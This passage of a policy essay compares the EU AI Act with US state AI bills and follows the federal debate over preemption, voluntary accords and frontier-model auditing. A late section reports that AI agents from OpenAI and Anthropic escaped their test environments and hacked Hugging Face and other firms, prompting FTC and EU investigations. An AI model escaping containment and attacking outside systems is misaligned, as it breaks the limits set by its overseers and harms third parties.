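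When Ball wrote that more than a dozen states were "implementing" such laws, only Colorado had passed one, Senate Bill 24-205, in May 2024. He listed ten other states, two of which had no bill yet. His evidence from the bills' wording is much stronger. Virginia's House Bill 2094 exempted AI from its high-risk category under four conditions, such as performing "a narrow procedural task", and these match the AI Act's almost word for word. Ball also noted that leading members of a working group of state legislators had introduced many of the bills. The Future of Privacy Forum, the non-profit that ran the group, denied coordinating them.

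R Street made the same charge against the Virginia bill, writing that it "builds on the failed regulatory model" of the EU. The legislature passed the bill narrowly, by 21 votes to 19 in the Senate, and Governor Glenn Youngkin vetoed it on 24 March 2025. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, then compared the bill with the Act in detail. Its paper *After the Virginia AI Bill Was Vetoed* concludes that the differences "hugely" outweigh the similarities.

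| | AI Act | Virginia HB 2094 | Colorado SB 24-205 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definition of AI | International (OECD) definition, including a system's degree of autonomy | Same source, without the passage on autonomy | As in Virginia |
| High-risk uses | More than 40 uses in eight areas, plus 20 types of product | Nine kinds of "consequential decision" | "Consequential decisions" |
| Exemptions from high-risk status | Four conditions | The same four, plus 19 named types of system | Two of the four |
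| Developer's duties | Nine requirements for each system and ten for the company | Two | Mainly documentation and disclosure |
| Duties of the business using the system | Four | Three, including an impact assessment | Risk plan and impact assessment |
| Enforcement | National authorities that can inspect premises and withdraw products; fines up to €15 million or 3% of turnover | State attorney general; $1,000 to $10,000 for an intentional violation | State attorney general |

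The laws differ most in what they regulate. *An American's Guide to the EU AI Act* (Kaminski and Selbst, 2026) explains that the Act is modeled on EU product-safety law. A company with ten high-risk systems must therefore make sure each one meets the technical requirements. The Virginia bill would have placed two sets of duties on the company itself, however many systems it had. The company could have met most of those duties by following an established standard, such as the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's risk framework. CSIS doubts that the comparable international standard would fully satisfy even one of the Act's obligations.

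Ball and CSIS are largely answering different questions. The drafters did use European text, as Ball says, and that is enough for a de jure Brussels effect, but CSIS is right that they left out most of the burden. The four exemptions are Ball's best proof of copying, but copying them made the Virginia bill less burdensome because they reduce the number of systems it covers.

The critics have a point about small organisations. Without the passage on autonomy, both state laws could cover simple, decades-old software that the Act leaves out. The Virginia bill also put more of the work on businesses and public bodies that use AI than on the companies that develop it. CSIS, which otherwise rejects the comparison with Europe, asks readers to imagine a public school trying to apply a highly technical 50-page standard.

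Ball's cost estimate is much less reliable. He used the CEPS study to suggest that such laws could add up to 17% to any company's AI spending, a step CEPS had criticised in Mueller's estimate. He also gave 5 to 15% as the more normal cost, but that range appears to be the Commission's figure for the share of AI systems that are high-risk. He wrote that anyone could sue under Virginia's bill, whereas CSIS describes enforcement by the attorney general.

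Governor Jared Polis complained of a "complex compliance regime" when he signed Colorado's law, and a task force spent months on amendments but agreed only on minor ones. In August 2025 the legislature postponed the start from February to 30 June 2026, so no business had to comply in the first two years after the signing. Colorado therefore offers almost no evidence yet of how European-style duties affect American companies.

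States have kept legislating on AI, but the number of laws they pass is a poor measure of European influence. GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (2026) counts nearly 1,200 bills and 150 enacted laws by July 2026. One of those laws, in Illinois, requires AI labs to have an independent body audit their safety practices, which no other American jurisdiction does. The centre describes it as the third part of what looks like a coordinated set of laws. In R Street Institute's *European Union AI regulation is both model and warning for U.S. lawmakers*, Thierer uses a separate name for the spread of state rules, the "Sacramento Effect".

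Similar laws can also have a common source. The EU and Virginia both took their definition of AI from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, which adopted it in 2019 with the first Trump administration's approval. California passed a law in 2018 requiring some bots to identify themselves, three years before the Commission proposed the AI Act. Siegmann and Anderljung admit that it is hard to distinguish a government copying the EU from one responding to the same problem.

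Other scholars expect a weaker Brussels effect. Alex Engler of the Brookings Institution predicted in 2022 that the AI Act would have only a "limited" one. Crum (2025), in *Brussels effect or experimentalism?*, contrasts the idea with a theory in which the Act is one of several approaches and regulators learn from one another. The Virginia bill fits that theory quite well, since its drafters took some European definitions, added American standards and enforcement, and dropped the product-safety system.

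### Companies that leave and companies that stay

The critics' first two arguments are in tension. They cite products that companies keep out of Europe as evidence that the Act harms Europeans, and the Brussels effect as evidence that it harms Americans. The same product can hardly support both arguments. When a company withholds a product from Europe, it splits its markets, and its American customers can go on using a version that EU law hasn't shaped, which is evidence against the de facto route.

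The best reply is that companies differ in how much they depend on European customers. A startup with few of them may leave Europe, while a company that earns billions there stays and sells a single version everywhere because that is cheaper. Europeans then lose the startup's product, and Americans get the large company's altered one. This is consistent with Bradford's conditions, and it means both harms can occur in the same industry.

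The reply works best for general-purpose models, where a second version could require another round of training. If a developer meets the Act's duties on systemic risk by changing how it trains a model, Americans will probably get the changed model too. Whether that harms them depends on the change. For example, a model that gives less help to someone building a weapon is safer for Americans as well as Europeans.

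The critics still cannot count in full both the harm to Americans from EU rules and the harm to Europeans from losing products. If more large companies stay in Europe and comply, the case that the rules reach Americans is stronger, but Europeans lose fewer products.

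## The call for the United States to take a different path

Congress cannot stop a company from selling Americans a product designed for Europe, but it can decide how much American law to add. The critics want very little that is specific to AI. Inserra would treat most uses of AI as "innocent until proven guilty" and deal with problems in six ways:

- Enforcing existing law, for example by prosecuting a fraudster who uses AI to make a scam more realistic.
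- Developing norms, best practices and voluntary codes of conduct.
- Keeping the market competitive, so that unhappy customers can go elsewhere.
- Certification by private third parties.
- Teaching AI literacy, so that people learn to spot misuse, as most have learned to ignore emails from Nigerian princes.
- Federal preemption, meaning a federal law that overrides state laws on the same subject.

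Most of this is soft law, which guides behaviour without binding anyone. Only existing law and preemption have legal force, so the plan depends mainly on those two. Inserra makes an exception for uses such as autonomous weapons, which he thinks justify extreme caution.

Alden Abbott is a Mercatus scholar and a former general counsel of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection and competition law. In *Should the Federal Government Regulate Artificial Intelligence?*, Abbott (2024) answers "no, not at this time" to the question of whether the United States should follow Europe, arguing that ordinary criminal and civil law already covers AI. One of his examples is a Justice Department investigation into the use of AI software to fix rents.

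On 21 May 2025 Thierer, by then at R Street, made the argument to a House subcommittee. In his *Testimony, Hearing on “AI Regulation and the Future of US Leadership”*, he warned that American developers risked being squeezed between the "Brussels Effect" of European rules and the "Sacramento Effect" of state ones. Legislators had introduced more than 1,000 AI-related bills in less than five months. Thierer asked Congress for a "learning period moratorium" on state AI rules, citing as precedents a 1998 law against special state taxes on internet access and a 2004 law that held back regulation of commercial spaceflight.

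The Sacramento effect works much like the Brussels effect. An article in Lawfare compares it to California's pork rules, which led farmers across the country to change how they raised pigs. The farmers could have kept separate pigs for California, but a developer cannot split a model's training that way. A moratorium would address the Sacramento effect but not the Brussels effect. Thierer told Congress to address both, but he proposed a remedy only for the states.

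### The hiring program without an AI Act

Under the critics' plan, these rules and pressures would apply to the CV-sorting program in place of checks before sale:

| Part of the plan | Effect on the CV-sorting program |
|---|---|
| Civil rights law | An applicant or the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission can sue an employer whose use of the program discriminates |
| Law on deceptive practices | The FTC or a state attorney general can act against a vendor that falsely advertises the program as unbiased |
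| Product-defect and common law | An employer may be able to sue the vendor over a faulty program |
| Best practices and certification | The vendor can test for bias and pay for a private certificate if customers want one |
| AI literacy | Employers learn to ask how the vendor tested the program |
| Preemption | States cannot add AI-specific duties like Colorado's |

Thierer would still let states pass rules that apply to every technology, as long as they did not interfere with interstate commerce in AI. A state could perhaps require employers to explain why they rejected an applicant, whether a person or a program made the decision.

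The legal protection in the first row of the table is weaker than it looks. Nobody programmed the software to prefer men, so a lawsuit would probably rely on disparate impact, the doctrine that a neutral-looking practice can be illegal if it screens out far more women than men without good reason. In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to give such cases low priority. Applicants can still sue, though few will know that they have reason to. Thierer cited a 2023 joint statement by the heads of four agencies, made under President Biden, as evidence that agencies could deal with AI. By the time he testified, the statutes were the same, but the government had become less willing to use them in this kind of case.

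### Trahan's reply

At the same hearing, Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, called the supposed conflict between AI regulation and startups "a false choice". According to States Newsroom, she credited American success to investment in science, immigration policies that favour founders, lenient bankruptcy laws and a tolerance for risk. She said it was "false and disingenuous" to blame EU regulation for Europe's shortage of large technology firms, and added that the United States could learn from how the EU protects consumers online.

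Trahan's explanation fits the economic evidence better than Thierer's claim that Europe "decimated" its digital sector through over-regulation. But it doesn't address his complaint about a startup that has to follow dozens of different state laws.

Two law professors interviewed for the same article agreed with only half of the critics' plan. Peter Salib of the University of Houston thought that an American AI Act would be too comprehensive and that existing law could cover discrimination by algorithms, but he thought the states' narrow, case-by-case laws had worked well. Stavros Gadinis of Berkeley could not see why Congress opposed the state laws, since most dealt with specific matters such as keeping sexually explicit AI content away from children.

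Relying on existing law and preempting state law are therefore separate proposals, and preemption is harder to defend while Congress has passed so little AI law of its own. The New York State Senate's *When it Comes to AI Policy, Congress Shouldn’t Cut States off at the Knees*, a reply to Thierer and his co-author Kevin Frazier, argues that the real alternative to state laws is "essentially zero enduring federal AI law" rather than a coherent federal law.

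### Where the allies part

The Foundation for American Innovation initially took a position close to Cato's. Its *America Cannot Afford to Be like Europe in Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2023) criticises rules based on what a technology "could" or "might" do and warns that heavy regulation would make the United States "another innovation desert".

The foundation's *Europe Blunders on AI*, which appeared in City Journal after the European Parliament passed the Act in March 2024, also opposes the high-risk rules. It objects that they put CV filters in the same tier as medical devices, which can kill if they fail, and argues that anti-discrimination law is enough for hiring software. But it calls special scrutiny of the developers of the most advanced models the Act's "most reasonable and well-targeted provision". It recommends oversight of those developers and narrow rules for catastrophic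 risks, such as a model that can design biological weapons.

The essay also urges Congress to write into law a similar part of Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. Four months later, Inserra attacked that order as precautionary and objected to the standards it set for developers. The two think tanks, both with Koch ties, disagreed about the most powerful models, although they agreed about hiring software.

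Dean Ball is hard to place in either camp. He campaigned against state AI laws, but in an interview with Wiblin in September 2025 he took the possibility of superintelligence seriously. He favoured measures useful whether or not superintelligence arrives, because many steps against catastrophic risk also make ordinary products more reliable.

In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock use a similar idea to propose an alternative to Thierer's approach. They would avoid over-regulation for now but build up the government's information, expertise and legal powers so that it could regulate competently if the need became clear. This addresses the critics' worry about premature rules without assuming that rules will never be necessary. Winter and Bullock doubt that the market can manage the gravest risks, because competition pushes companies to spend too little on safety and outsiders bear much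 of the harm.

### From the moratorium to the White House accord

In 2025, the House passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws as part of the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, a large budget bill. *Strangling AI, One State at a Time* (Nicastro, 2025) recounts that the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium hours before passing the bill. LawAI, a legal research institute, notes that Congress has used preemption to deregulate before, as when it stopped states from regulating airline fares in 1978. But it calls the AI moratorium unprecedented in its scope and in offering no federal AI policy to replace the state laws.

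Late in 2025, supporters tried to add a similar provision to the annual defence bill, according to the AI Now Institute, which opposes preemption. In December, Trump signed an executive order in favour of a single national approach, though the Cato Institute points out that the order let states keep enforcing laws that are not specific to AI. The White House followed with a legislative proposal in March 2026. Free-market commentators liked its light touch, but Truth on the Market's *Guardrails, Not Roadblocks* (2026) describes it as thin on details and says Congress is unlikely ever to fully enact it.

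The most developed bill came from Trahan herself. In June 2026 she and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, released a draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. Mollenkamp of CQ Roll Call reports that it would preempt state laws on AI development for three years. It would also require developers of the most advanced models, known as frontier models, to hire outside auditors licensed by a federal body. According to Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far*, the auditors would judge whether a company's precautions against catastrophe are adequate and whether it follows its own safety policy.

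The draft contains two items from Inserra's list, preemption and third-party certification, but makes the certification compulsory. The Cato Institute (2026) welcomed it, "regardless of its specifics", as a sign that Congress was taking responsibility for AI policy. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) considers it the best federal safety framework for frontier AI so far, but thinks its sweeping preemption would make it do more harm than good. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* accepts a role for private auditors only if the government approves them and can step in when they fail.

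The White House meanwhile chose voluntary measures. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) describes an August meeting with the leading AI companies about a voluntary framework for frontier models. On 29 September companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments discussed in *What's In A Name?* (2026) by the law firm Arnold & Porter. Reuters reports in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, have agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December.

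The accord is the closest the United States has come to the critics' plan for frontier AI, because it combines voluntary commitments with outside checks. But it does not preempt any state law, and it is too early to tell whether the companies will keep their commitments.

### How much the Koch network influenced policy

Analysts at Americans for Prosperity, a Koch-funded group, asked for policies much like these in March 2025, according to documents that DeSmog reviewed. They wrote to the federal office preparing the White House AI Action Plan, complaining that more than 800 state proposals to regulate AI were "couched in fear of the technology". They said the government should help innovation by "keeping itself out of the way". The plan came out in July with a promise to reject "bureaucratic red tape", and the White House website published the group's praise for it.

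The evidence proves lobbying and agreement, but not that the lobbying caused the agreement. Trump had commissioned the plan in January, in an order about removing barriers to American AI leadership, so the administration favoured deregulation before the letter arrived. Chevron, Meta and IBM also praised the plan. The filings DeSmog describes concern energy and state laws, and none of its evidence deals with the EU AI Act.

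Ball's role in the plan is better evidence of influence. He was "intimately involved in the drafting", according to a webinar that DeSmog cites, and Wiblin calls him the plan's lead writer. He had developed his case against state AI laws partly at Mercatus, so his role shows a think tank's ideas reaching government through a former employee. It does not show that a donor told him what to write, or that another adviser would have written something different.

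The failed moratorium on state AI laws shows the limits of the network's power. Americans for Prosperity ran a $20 million campaign for the One Big Beautiful Bill Act and claimed to have helped it pass, but the Senate removed the moratorium from the bill.

### Cato's position in autumn 2026

By autumn 2026 the debate in Washington had moved from hiring software to catastrophic risk. Huddleston (2026), in *No, AI Is Not About to End the World*, argued in September that there are better ways to balance the risks than "shutting down innovation". Frazier (2026), in *A Constitutional Yellow Light on a FINRA for AI*, would limit new forms of oversight to clear market failures and to cases where uncertainty about the rules holds back important development. (FINRA is the private body that oversees American stockbrokers.)

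That position leaves room for some federal action. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, Londoño (2026) responded to a frontier AI framework from Democratic Senator Maria Cantwell by saying that a federal framework could help if it unified the rules and preempted state ones. A few days later, in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, Londoño (2026) called a voluntary agreement between the White House and leading AI companies "in many ways a positive step" but said it left other questions unanswered.

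Democrats won both houses of Congress in November. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* (2026), Londoño expects many members to want heavy regulation but thinks the threat of a presidential veto could push them towards a lighter law. Thierer is more pessimistic in R Street Institute's *What the Midterms Mean for Technology and AI* (2026), predicting investigations and subpoenas, no comprehensive federal law and a growing patchwork of state rules. If he is right, the critics will avoid an American AI Act but will not get preemption, which is much of what they wanted from Congress.

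Both think tanks oppose a pause in AI development. R Street Institute's *The Sanders-Casar “Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act” is AI Authoritarianism* (2026) attacks a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar that would impose such a pause, create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence, and allow prison sentences of up to 20 years. The bill goes far beyond the EU's law, which regulates the most powerful models but does not stop companies from building them.

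### AI agents that left their tests

Opponents of the critics' plan say it would leave serious harms without a regulator. In *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026) compare relying on old laws to the shortcuts programmers take to finish software on time, which save work now but make later changes harder. They want Congress to create a new expert agency.

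In 2026, AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic got out of their test environments and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and three other firms. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that the European Commission could open formal investigations of both companies as early as December.

The Commission may find that its law, though written for AI, does not apply to this kind of testing. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports that lawyers dispute the Act's reach, and some argue that an exemption for research covers such tests.

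American authorities used older consumer protection law to investigate Anthropic and OpenAI. CBS News, in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026), reports that the FTC confirmed in October that it had subpoenaed both companies over possible violations, in an investigation that began in the summer. The FTC later demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. Wimbish and Dayen (2026), in *Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI*, had argued from the left for using existing law a month earlier in The American Prospect.

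The FTC's investigation is good evidence for the critics. Existing law reached the same two companies as the AI Act, and the FTC issued subpoenas before the European Commission opened a formal case. But the FTC's power covers unfair and deceptive practices, which lets it act against a company that misled customers about safety. It has no general rules on how to contain a model during a test. The main federal hacking law is also a poor fit, because it punishes people who break into computers intentionally.

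The investigation is awkward for the critics too, because it is hard to rely on the FTC to fill gaps in the law and also object when it stretches its powers. Inserra warned in 2024 that agencies such as the FTC might "coerce" AI developers into consent decrees, settlements that a court can enforce. Axios reports in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026) that Anthropic expects possible changes to how it designs its models. If a settlement requires such changes, an agency will have regulated AI design without a new law from Congress or a published rule that other companies can follow.

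Writing for Cato in *Senator Sanders’ Call for an AI Pause Conflates Different Issues*, Londoño (2026) blames human error for the Anthropic incident and a similar one at Meta, because testers accidentally gave the models internet access. He considers OpenAI's case more serious because its model found a more complex attack than the testers intended. He writes that loss of control "should be taken seriously", but that the remedy is better test environments. He argues that a pause would let attackers catch up with the people who use advanced models to defend computer systems.

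This is a reasonable argument against a pause, but it leaves open who should make sure the tests improve. If careless testing caused the incidents, that is a reason for someone outside the company to check the testing. Lawsuits may work fairly well for a victim like Hugging Face, which can discover a break-in and hire lawyers, but they would work badly after a catastrophe, when the damage could far exceed what any AI company could pay.

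Londoño himself recognised part of the problem in the Cato Institute's *Cato’s Londoño* (2026), where he criticised the White House's August framework for being secret and asked how the public would know that the models were safe. He also asked whether a laboratory that made a false safety claim would still be liable for damage after the government had approved its model. A voluntary commitment cannot settle that question, so Congress or the courts would have to.
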